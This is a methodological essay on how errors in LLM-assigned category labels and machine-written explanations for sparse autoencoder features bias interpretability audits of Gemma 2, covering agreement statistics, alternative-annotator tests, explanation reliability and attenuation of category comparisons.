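If two people who apply the codebook independently usually choose the same category, the codebook is clear enough for others to reproduce their coding, and human codes are a reasonable reference. High agreement doesn't show that the codes are right, though. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Two coders who read only the explanation of feature 4127 would probably make the same mistake.

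Because only one person applied the Gemma 2 codebook, its reliability is unknown, and the kappa of 0.45 for 2B alignment is hard to interpret. If two people following the same prompt would reach only 0.50, the labeller is nearly as good as a second person and the main problem is the codebook. If they would reach 0.90, the codebook is fine and the labeller is poor. I think the first possibility is plausible, given how broad the alignment category is, but we can't tell from the published data. The author could have coded some of the features again a few weeks later, which would have revealed careless slips but not a consistent misreading.

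Agreement between the labeller and a human is evidence only of how often the labeller reproduces that person's codes on features like those in the sample. The confusion matrix comes from this comparison, so any later correction depends on it.

The labeller's agreement with itself is the easiest to measure. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend checking it across repeated runs of one prompt, different prompts, and different models. In their tests on the kinds of text that business researchers study, changes such as rewording the prompt or switching models shifted the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. If trivial rewording changes a feature's category, the auditor has no good reason to trust any one version of the label.

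Stable labels can still be wrong. The labeller might wrongly put feature 4127 under alignment on every run. Different models can also share an error, so agreement between them is no substitute for human codes. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 models caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

### Testing whether a model can stand in for a coder

Kappa between the model and a human coder has no obvious passing mark, because human coders also disagree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing directly whether the model matches the other coders as well as a human coder does.

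The test needs at least three human coders who coded the same items. The researcher leaves out one coder at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or the omitted coder agrees with more of the remaining coders. Suppose coder A puts feature 4127 under alignment, while coders B and C and the model put it under style. With A left out, the model matches both remaining coders and A matches neither, so the model wins. With B left out, the model and B each match C but not A, so they tie. Leaving out C also gives a tie.

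Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as coder $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which coder $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats coder $j$ if a statistical test supports

$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the savings from using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the coders are experts, 0.15 for skilled non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders after a correction for testing several of them.

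"The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge" recommends at least three coders, because with two there is no consensus to compare against. Between 50 and 100 items were usually enough with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and 100 to 150 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The paper tests six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting. But results varied a lot within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for colour features and struggled with shape features. An auditor should therefore test each category separately, since a labeller that passes for formatting may fail for honesty.

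The basic version has a serious weakness with rare categories, which Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three expert coders agree on the labels of 100 features, five of which concern honesty. A labeller that never uses the honesty category but ties with each coder on the other 95 features has a $\rho^f_j$ of 0.95 and a $\rho^h_j$ of 1. It passes because 0.95 is more than 1 − 0.2, even though it found none of the honesty features. Calderon and colleagues correct this by weighting each item by the inverse of its category's frequency, which any audit with small categories needs to do. The five honesty features then count as much as the other 95 together, so $\rho^f_j$ drops to 0.5 and the labeller fails.

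They also offer a variant for projects with only one expert, which would suit the Gemma 2 audit. The author's codes would serve as the reference, and several non-experts would code the same features. Testing whether the labeller matches the author more closely than the non-experts do would show whether it is better than cheap human coders, but the test would still assume that the author's reading of the codebook is correct.

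A newer test doesn't require the same people to code every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws three human codes for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and calculates alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the model passes if we can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the humans' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04 when the model's labels are included. The labeller that never uses the honesty category would fail this test because the human coders agree perfectly, so 10% of their disagreement is zero.

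Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Every model passed on a dataset about sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on one about loneliness, where the human coders' alpha was 0.90. On one image dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

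About 100 items were often enough for this test too, though yes-no categories need more. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because at very low agreement even random labels can pass. That threshold is only a minimum, and most audits should have much higher agreement. Passing shows only that the labeller is roughly as good as one more coder from the same pool, so a bad labeller can pass if the coders are also bad.

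### Why high agreement can't guarantee a sound estimate

Coders can disagree because of random slips or because one of them consistently misreads a rule. Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to show how much this difference matters. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels in five categories, then added errors to imitate human coding at kappa levels from 0 to 1. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 items with the flawed labels and tested it on the remaining 1,000 against both the flawed and the correct labels.

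When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the flawed ones, because it had learned the real pattern and some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test labels. When the simulated coder overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too, so at low kappa its score against the flawed labels was misleadingly high. If the real pattern was very strong, this happened only when kappa was below about 0.55, but if the pattern was weak, it could happen even when kappa was above 0.80, which passes the usual threshold.

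The same distinction applies to an audit that averages effects over categories, although such an audit doesn't train a classifier and Reidsma and Carletta expected other uses of coded data to have their own problems. The invented confusion matrix for 100 features in the first section has a kappa of 0.57 whether its ten misfiled features are a random mix or mostly style features with unusually large effects on the loss. Only the second case would seriously mislead the auditor about alignment. Camuffo and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and others, make the same point about regressions, where labels that are 95% accurate can still produce badly biased estimates if the errors are related to the variables under study. The size of the bias depends on the whole confusion matrix and on the effects of the misfiled features.

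To check whether disagreements are random, Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing for a correlation between their codes. Random slips should produce no correlation. The test needs at least three categories, because with a yes-no category the two answers on a disputed item are always opposites.

For yes-no categories, the auditor can compare the two directions of disagreement. In 2B alignment they are almost equal, with 22 features included only by the labeller and 24 only by the coder. In 9B style, the labeller included five features that the coder rejected and excluded 44 that the coder accepted. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would almost never occur. The labeller and the coder were applying different rules, and reading the 44 explanations might well show how the rules differed. The explanations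 could, for instance, be about tone or the layout of code.

Equal numbers in the two directions don't prove that the errors are random. The 22 extra features in 2B alignment might have something in common, such as being active on very many tokens. The auditor can check by comparing how often the disputed and undisputed features are active and, where possible, what happens when each is ablated alone.

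### How many features to code

With 300 features, the interval for 2B alignment extends about 0.15 on either side of kappa. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to 0.10 on either side would take about 650 features, and narrowing it to 0.05 would take about 2,600.

A small pilot gives little evidence about whether a codebook passes a threshold. Suppose two people code 50 features for a category that covers 17% of them, and their kappa is 0.70. The interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.97. If their kappa were 0.75, they would need about 460 features for the lower end of the interval to reach 0.667. The alternative annotator test can work with fewer features because its question is coarser and it includes an allowance in the model's favour.

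It usually makes more sense to plan the sample around precision and recall, since these say what an ablated set contains and what it leaves out. To estimate a share $p$ to within $h$ on either side with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

$$m = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

features of the relevant kind. In the worst case, where $p$ is one half, $m$ is 96 for a margin of ten percentage points and 384 for five. The 2B alignment sample has 49 for precision (those the labeller put in the category) and 51 for recall (those the coder put there). Precision is therefore 55%, with an interval from about 41% to 69%, and recall is 53%, with an interval from about 39% to 67%.

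Precision is fairly cheap to estimate even for a rare category, because the auditor can draw 96 features directly from those with the label. Recall is much more expensive, since nobody knows in advance which features are true members. With purely random sampling, the number to code grows quickly as the category gets rarer:

| True share of features in the category | To estimate recall within 10 points | To estimate recall within 5 points |
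|---|---|---|
| 17% | 565 | 2,260 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 7,680 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |

An honesty category could easily be in the bottom row. Checking a few hundred features that the labeller left out, and finding no missed members, is only weak evidence that it missed few overall. If none of 300 such features concerns honesty, the true share among the rest could still be as high as about 1%. In an SAE with 65,000 features, like the one for the smaller Gemma 2 model, that would mean up to 650 missed features. If the labeller had correctly found 400, its recall could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. Coding extra features that are likely to be members, and weighting the results to account for this selection, can narrow that range with much less coding than random sampling would need.

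## Errors in the explanations that the labeller reads

The labeller in the Gemma 2 audit and the author who checked its labels read the same machine-written explanations from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the explanations fit the features.

Suppose someone shuffled the explanations, so that each of the smaller model's 65,000 or so features had another feature's description. The labeller and the author would still read the same 300 texts and give the same answers, so kappa for alignment would still be 0.45. But the labels would have no connection to the features that the auditor switches off.

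Real explanations are much better than shuffled ones, but Ferrao and colleagues did not measure how much better. Neuronpedia's explanations came without quality scores, and calculating the scores would have required more computing power than the team had.

### How repeatable explanation scores are

Scores might not have helped much. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested four common ones. In each, a language model reads the explanation and then does a task:

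- **Simulation:** predict how active the feature is on each token, as in the common check described earlier.
- **Detection:** tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.
- **Fuzzing:** judge whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Purity:** rate how well passages fit the explanation. The score is high if the feature is most active on the passages that fit.

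The researchers took features from SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of activating passages, the model that writes the explanation, and the explanation's wording. For each change, they calculated an intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

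Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across conditions. By the usual convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and anything below 0.5 is poor. Each cell gives Pythia first and then Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
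| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation has little effect on simulation or detection scores, but all four scores have poor reliability when the passages are redrawn from the same corpus. This instability does not show up in averages. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora, while individual features changed rank. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. An auditor who kept only the best-explained features could therefore get a largely different set from a second run.

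The corpus results are harder to interpret, because a feature for code comments may legitimately score differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between two corpora of general web text, where such specialisation is a less likely cause.

A low ICC can also arise when features differ little in quality, because small fluctuations then reshuffle the ranking, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations changed. van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations stayed similar in meaning even when their scores varied, so categories based on them may be more stable than the scores. An auditor could check this by using a fresh draw to generate new explanations for a few hundred features, then labelling those features again.

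All these figures measure how stable the scores are, not whether the explanations are true. The researchers likewise describe their subject as reliability rather than validity. To find out whether an explanation is wrong, someone has to compare it with the feature.

### Explanations compared with activations

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for making this comparison, which three experts used on an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. The experts read passages on which a feature was active, along with explanations from three language models, and judged whether the explanations fit. They estimated that 45% to 51% of the features were well explained, and that another 43% to 46% were active on passages with no coherent pattern. The explanations missed a real pattern for only 5% to 9% of the features.

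These percentages are weak evidence. Each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. One author later coded 233 of the features more carefully, with help from a language model. The experts' own judgements had a macro-F1 (the average F1 across categories) of 0.60 to 0.65 when measured against those codes, and the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29.

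The features with no coherent pattern had explanations like all the others, so a labeller that reads only the explanation can't tell that there was nothing to explain. If such features are common in an audit, many labels will be arbitrary, however well the labeller reads the explanations.

An explanation can also fit every passage it was based on and still be too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages like the ones that activated a feature, then measured how often the feature was active on them. Among 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poor imitation by the language model does not explain these failures, because annotators rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate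 a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it.

A feature described as "harmful requests" may therefore respond to only some harmful requests. Its category would be correct, but ablating it would remove less of the concept than the description suggests.

The most direct evidence on categories comes from a study of storytelling. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, found 4,435 SAE features in three models that are more active on text that reads more like a story. They put each feature in one of three categories, depending on which quality of the text its activity tracked most closely: agency (characters who act and experience), event sequencing or world building. Then they tried to predict the category from the Neuronpedia explanation alone. The table gives macro-F1:

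| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on explanations | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Language model with no training examples | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Chance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The language model with no training examples is the closest to an audit's labeller. Its scores are above chance, so the explanations contain some information about the categories, but often not enough. Three Gemma features have the explanations "punctuation marks and sentence endings", "end punctuation in sentences" and "punctuation and sentence-ending cues". No labeller could tell from those phrases that, by their activity, the first feature belongs to agency, the second to event sequencing and the third to world building.

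The task was harder than the one in the Gemma 2 audit because all the features were related to stories, and a feature whose activity tracks two qualities almost equally well could be put in either category by a small margin. Telling alignment features from formatting features should be easier, so these scores are not estimates of the error rate in that audit.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

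Even a correct account of what activates a feature can be a poor guide to what ablating it will do, because that depends on the feature's effect on the output. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested explanations of individual neurons by intervening on the neurons. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary, even high-confidence explanations had little causal efficacy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) proposed describing features by their effects on output instead. One of their methods, Token Change, is based on which tokens become more or less likely when the feature is amplified. They found that combining descriptions of inputs and outputs produced more faithful explanations.

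In the storytelling study by Liu, Joshi and colleagues, ablating Gemma's agency features lowered ratings of event sequencing in its stories by 1.96 points on a five-point scale, while ablating the event-sequencing features lowered them by only 1.55. These categories came from measured activity, so bad explanations can't be why the agency features had the larger effect.

Steering a feature once to confirm its label can also mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend a "steering grid", which tests a single feature, a set of features and a random direction, each at several strengths. In a small Qwen model, they tested a feature that had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts". Here is how often the model wrote disclaimers when asked about itself:

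| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature removed disclaimers, which shouldn't happen if it simply promoted them. At +500, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. Some of this change came from damage to the output, since only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition. The Gemma feature with the same kind of label is a clearer case because the text stayed almost as varied as normal. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%, and the use of a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%.

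It isn't clear how common such switches are. A planned screen of 50 Qwen features found no further coherent case, but strong steering had already degraded the model's text, which would make other cases hard to see. An auditor running an ablation mainly needs to know what happens when the feature's ordinary activity disappears. Strong amplification can show that a label is too narrow, but it doesn't show what the ablation will do.

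*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called DAFI that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. DAFI then tests these descriptions and revises them for up to ten rounds. To test its description of what activates a feature, it writes texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% on this test, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent called SAGE. For describing effects on output, it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change.

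The researchers then compared what activated a feature with what it promoted, using 215 features that had good descriptions of both. The two had different meanings in 70.7% of these features. This number overstates the problem for an audit, because many of the differences would not change a feature's category. One feature responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai", which are both subject matter. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Its activations place it under subject matter, but its effect is closer to style. The published percentages don't show how many features change category like this, which an auditor would need to know.

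Language models did most of the scoring. As a check, two researchers rated 40 features without seeing DAFI's scores, and their pass-or-fail judgements matched the automatic ones for 95.0% and 92.5% of the features. This check covered the description of the connection, so it provides only indirect evidence about the other two descriptions. DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature. At that rate, 300 features would take about 230 million tokens, and the smaller Gemma 2 model's whole SAE would take about 50 billion. For now, such a tool is more practical for checking a subsample than for replacing every explanation in an audit.

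### How the two stages of error combine

A label can be wrong because the explanation points to the wrong category, or because the labeller misreads the explanation. Let $T$ be the category that fits the feature's activations, $E$ the category a careful reader would choose from the explanation, and $L$ the category the labeller assigns. Each equals 1 if the category is alignment and 0 otherwise.

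The first stage goes from $T$ to $E$, with recall $r_1$ and specificity $s_1$. The second goes from $E$ to $L$, with recall $r_2$ and specificity $s_2$. (Recall is also called sensitivity.) Assume for now that the labeller's errors don't depend on $T$ once $E$ is known. A true alignment feature can then get the alignment label in two ways. Either both stages are right, or the explanation is wrong and the labeller's mistake cancels the error:

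$$P(L=1 \mid T=1) = r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-s_2)$$

A feature that doesn't belong can also get the label in two ways:

$$P(L=1 \mid T=0) = (1-s_1)r_2 + s_1(1-s_2)$$

The difference between these two probabilities is the recall of the whole chain plus its specificity minus one, a quantity known as Youden's $J$. It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the true category. Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives

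$$J = (r_1 + s_1 - 1)(r_2 + s_2 - 1) = J_1 J_2$$

So the two stages multiply. Here is an invented example:

| | Explanation | Labeller | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| $J$ | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 features concern alignment, as judged by their activations, and the labeller puts 244 features in the alignment category. A coder who reads the same explanations without error will confirm 168 of the 244, so precision appears to be 69% and recall 70%. But only 116 of the 244 are alignment features by their activations, so the real precision is 48% and recall is 58%.

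With shuffled explanations, $J_1$ is zero, so the product $J_1 J_2$ is also zero, however well the labeller reads. For alignment in the smaller Gemma 2 model, $J_2$ is 0.44, calculated from the published counts. Nobody has measured $J_1$ for that audit, but if it were 0.7, $J$ for the whole chain would be 0.31. Precision plus negative predictive value minus one determines how much label errors shrink a difference between categories. This quantity also multiplies across the stages under the same assumption.

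The assumption may look safe because the labeller never sees the feature. But the explanation's text can link the two kinds of error. Suppose half of the features belong to the category, 15% of the explanations point the wrong way and the labeller misreads 20%, with errors equally common in both directions. Then $J_1$ is 0.7 and $J_2$ is 0.6, as before. The result for the whole chain depends on how the errors overlap:

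| Which explanations the labeller misreads | Wrong labels | $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only correct ones | 35% | 0.30 |
| Correct and wrong ones equally often | 29% | 0.42 |
| All the wrong ones and a few correct ones | 5% | 0.90 |

The last row is an extreme case, but a milder version is plausible. The explanation of feature 4127 might read "expressions of honesty, such as 'to be honest' in reviews". A human coder might choose alignment because of the first part, while the labeller chooses style because the quoted phrase is a verbal habit. The labeller's answer would count as an error when compared with the human code, even though it fits the activations. Vague explanations have a similar effect if they are more likely to be wrong and also more likely to be misread.

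The errors can also overlap less than chance would predict. A wrong explanation may be a single word such as "honesty", which is easy to classify, while a correct explanation of a subtle feature may be long and full of qualifications. Most of the explanations the labeller misreads would then be correct ones, and $J$ would be below the product. The auditor can't distinguish these cases using agreement figures from the second stage, and so has to measure the whole chain.

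### Coding a subsample from the features themselves

The way to measure it is to code some features without using their explanations:

1. Draw features at random within each label, and keep a record of the sampling rates so that the results can be weighted later. For each feature, collect about 20 passages of the kind of text used in the ablation. Kim and colleagues took five from each quarter of the range of activation strength, which avoids judging a feature only by its strongest examples.
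2. Have two coders read only the passages and assign a category from the codebook, including "mixed" and "cannot tell".
3. Have a different person assign a category from the explanation alone.
4. Ablate each feature in passages where it is active, and show a coder the model's outputs with and without it, in random order. Include random directions of the same size as a control. The coder records what kind of change occurred, if any, and does not judge how large it is.

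Steps 2 and 3 need different people because explanations influence how coders read the passages. In Kim and colleagues' study, one expert read summaries of the explanations first and later reversed three judgements. The other two started with the passages and showed no such effect. If only one person is available, they should read the passages first, although their reading of the explanation will then not be independent.

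Comparing the labels with the codes from step 2 gives $J$ for the whole chain without assuming independence. The codes from step 3 help find which stage is weak. If the explanations are the main problem, a better explainer may help, or the auditor can let the labeller read the passages directly. If the explanations are mostly right and the labels are still wrong, the codebook or the labeller needs improving.

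The estimate will be rough. Its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(J) = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n_1} + \frac{s(1-s)}{n_0}}$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the recall and specificity of the whole chain, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of coded features inside and outside the category. For a simple random sample of 300 features with 60 in the category, the $J$ of 0.42 in the example would have a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.55. Sampling within labels requires a weighted version of the formula.

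The work is manageable. The experts in the study by Kim and colleagues took a little under a minute per feature to judge whether explanations fit. The more careful coding of 233 features took about eight hours, and at that rate each coder would need about ten hours for 300 features.

The output codes from step 4 should stay separate from the categories in step 2, to avoid the circularity described earlier. If the two often disagree, the auditor can still claim that features active on alignment-related text have a certain effect, but not that the model uses them to produce honest or safe behaviour.

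## How wrong labels bias a comparison between categories

Suppose an auditor ablates features one at a time, measures each feature's effect on the loss, and wants to know whether alignment features have larger effects than the rest. Wrong labels put some features in the wrong group. If the labeling errors are unrelated to effect size, they make the two groups look more alike than they are, and the auditor can calculate by how much from the confusion matrix.

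Label errors can create a difference between categories as well as hide one. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call the belief that errors can only hide a difference a widespread misconception. The belief is true for a simple regression with one predictor and errors unrelated to anything else in the analysis, but audits often don't meet those conditions.

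### The attenuation factor

Let $T$ be 1 if a feature truly belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't, and let $L$ be 1 if the labeller put it there. Together they divide the features into four groups. Write $\mu_{tl}$ for the average effect of the features with $T=t$ and $L=l$, $p$ for precision and $v$ for negative predictive value. The observed difference between labelled members and the rest is then

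$$D_{\text{obs}} = \big[p\,\mu_{11} + (1-p)\,\mu_{01}\big] - \big[(1-v)\,\mu_{10} + v\,\mu_{00}\big]$$

The left-hand bracket is the average for features with the label, which include both true members and features labelled by mistake. The right-hand bracket is the average for features without it, including members the labeller missed.

Now assume that the error is non-differential, so that once we know a feature's true category, its label tells us nothing more about its effect. The missed members then have the same average effect as the ones the labeller found, so $\mu_{11} = \mu_{10} = \mu_1$. Likewise, $\mu_{01} = \mu_{00} = \mu_0$. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

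$$D_{\text{obs}} = (p + v - 1)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The attenuation factor is $p + v - 1$, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the true category. The same factor applies to a regression of effects on the label, because the slope on a yes-or-no variable is the difference between the two groups' averages. Economists have known about this bias at least since Aigner (1973), *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*.

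In the invented confusion matrix for 100 features, precision is 60% and negative predictive value is 93.3%, so the factor is 0.53. If alignment features have an average effect of 3 units and other features 1 unit, the true difference is 2. The features labelled alignment average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and those not labelled alignment average 1.13. The auditor sees a difference of 1.07, a little over half the true one.

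The factor depends on how common the category is, because precision does. When the same labeller sorted 8,000 features of which only 400 concerned alignment, precision fell to 24% and the factor to 0.23. IARC's *Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, recommends that epidemiological studies put specificity ahead of recall when few people had an exposure, and the reverse when most people had it. An auditor studying a rare category such as honesty should likewise prefer a strict labeller that misses some members to a generous one.

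Without a validation sample the factor is unknown, but the auditor can still put limits on the true difference. Bollinger derived such limits in 1996, and Frazis and Loewenstein give a simple way to calculate them under fairly weak assumptions in *Estimating Linear Regressions with Mismeasured, Possibly Endogenous, Binary Explanatory Variables*. If the error is non-differential, the true difference is at least as large as the observed one. It also has an upper limit, because a gap above that limit would require more variation in the effects than the auditor measured.

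These effects hold on average, so a single audit can still overestimate a difference by chance, especially if it has few features. If auditors publish only statistically significant differences, those differences will tend to be overestimates.

### Factors for the Gemma 2 matrices

Ferrao and colleagues measured the effects of whole categories and not of single features, so the formula does not apply to their published results. Their matrices can still illustrate how much a feature-by-feature comparison would shrink with labels of this quality:

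| Matrix | Precision | Negative predictive value | Attenuation factor (95% interval) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B alignment | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.46 (0.31 to 0.60) | 0.45 |
| 2B style | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.89) | 0.75 |
| 9B alignment | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.49 (0.35 to 0.62) | 0.54 |
| 9B style | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) | 0.41 |

For the larger model, style has a lower kappa than alignment but a higher factor. The labeller missed 44 of the 67 features that the coder called style, which lowers kappa a lot. But those 44 make up only 16% of the comparison group of 272 features not labelled style, and 82% of the features labelled style are correct. For alignment, nearly half of the labelled features are wrong, which biases the comparison more. The intervals for the two factors overlap, so another sample might reverse their order, but the arithmetic still shows that an auditor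 can't infer the bias from kappa.

Agreement does affect statistical power. Under non-differential error, wrong labels multiply the correlation between category and effect by MCC. An auditor therefore needs about $1/\mathrm{MCC}^2$ times as many features to detect a small difference as reliably as with perfect labels. That is 5.0 times as many for 2B alignment, 1.7 for 2B style, 3.3 for 9B alignment and 4.7 for 9B style. Although 9B style labels would shrink the difference less than 9B alignment labels would, the auditor would need more features to detect it.

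Unequal shrinkage is itself a problem when an audit ranks categories. Suppose alignment and style features in the smaller model both had effects 2 units above those of other features. The auditor would see a difference of 0.91 for alignment and 1.64 for style, and could wrongly conclude that style matters 1.8 times as much. With the larger model's labels, style would appear to matter 1.4 times as much. Both estimates are too small, as the rule predicts, but comparing them exaggerates the importance of style relative to alignment.

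These factors also leave out errors in the explanations, which would usually shrink the differences further.

### Three or more categories

With several categories, the average effect of the features with label $l$ is a weighted mixture of all the true averages:

$$m_l = \sum_k P(T=k \mid L=l)\,\mu_k$$

This equation still assumes non-differential error, but wrong labels can now make one category appear to have an effect that comes from another. Suppose there are 100 alignment features, 100 style features and 800 others. Style features have an average effect of 9 and all the rest have an average of 1, so alignment is no different from "other". The labeller labels every "other" feature correctly but swaps the labels of 20 alignment features and 20 style features.

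| Category | True average | Average by label |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Style | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Other | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The gap between style and alignment shrinks from 8 to 4.8, as it would with two categories. But alignment now appears to have 2.6 times the effect of "other", although their true effects are equal. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* describes the same pattern for medical exposures with three levels. If only the upper two levels are confused with each other, the estimated difference between them shrinks, but comparisons with the lowest level can be biased in either direction.

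Wrong labels can also change the order of the categories. Suppose tone features have an average effect of 2, honesty features 3 and formatting features 9. If the labels for honesty are perfect but a quarter of the features labelled tone are really formatting, the tone group averages 3.75 and seems more important than honesty. *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect* (Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin, 1990) gives similar examples from epidemiology, in which the effect for a middle category moved away from the null or changed direction. In two of the examples, the overall trend also reversed. According to IARC, the trend can't reverse if the true risk always rises with exposure. This doesn't protect an audit, because categories like honesty and formatting have no natural order.

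Merging the categories into two doesn't solve the problem. In the example with 1,000 features, suppose the auditor compares alignment with everything else. The true averages are 1.0 and 1.89, so alignment features have smaller effects than the rest. By label, the averages are 2.6 and 1.71, so alignment features appear to have larger effects. This reversal can't be detected from the yes-or-no confusion matrix. Precision is 80%, negative predictive value is 98%, and the attenuation factor of 0.78 predicts a difference of −0.69, but the observed difference is +0.89. The formula fails because merging two of the three categories made a non-differential error differential. All the features wrongly labelled alignment are style features with large effects, while the features that the labeller correctly left out mostly have small ones.

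Automatic classifiers have produced such associations in real data. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2026) examines two programs that label speech in day-long recordings as coming from the child wearing the recorder, other children, women or men. In 6,638 clips of 15 seconds, human annotators found no correlation between how much the child and other children vocalised (−0.01). One program gave a correlation of 0.39 and the other gave 0.07. Both programs often confuse the child with other children, so speech from one also raises the count for the other.

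Elsewhere in the same data, the errors made a difference look smaller. In both programs' uncorrected counts, children without siblings heard about 40% fewer vocalisations from other children than children with siblings did. After a statistical correction, the figure was about 67%, which Gautheron and colleagues consider much more plausible. The programs' error rates alone would not have shown which results were too large and which were too small.

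### Confusion between alignment and style

To work out such biases for the Gemma 2 audit, we would need to know how often the labeller confused alignment with style, which the published matrices don't show. In the alignment matrix for the smaller model, the labeller called 22 features alignment that the coder did not. Some of them may be style features, but the matrix records the coder's answer only as "not-alignment-related".

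This gap can make a large difference. Suppose again that every style feature has an effect of 9 and every other feature has an effect of 1. The 74 features labelled style then average 8.5, since 69 of them are correct. The average for the 49 features labelled alignment depends on what the 22 are:

| Style features among the 22 | Average of features labelled alignment | Apparent ratio of style to alignment |
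|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| 11 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 22 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The true ratio is 9, and all three rows fit both of the smaller model's matrices. The two sets of labels don't overlap in this model, so any style feature with the alignment label must be one that the labeller failed to call style. The style matrix therefore limits how many style features can have the alignment label, but the labeller missed 25 style features in the sample, enough to account for all 22.

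At most five alignment features could have been mislabelled as style, because only five of the 74 style labels were wrong, unless the coder thought that some features belonged to both categories. Ferrao and colleagues also consider the reverse error, style features labelled as alignment, the greater risk.

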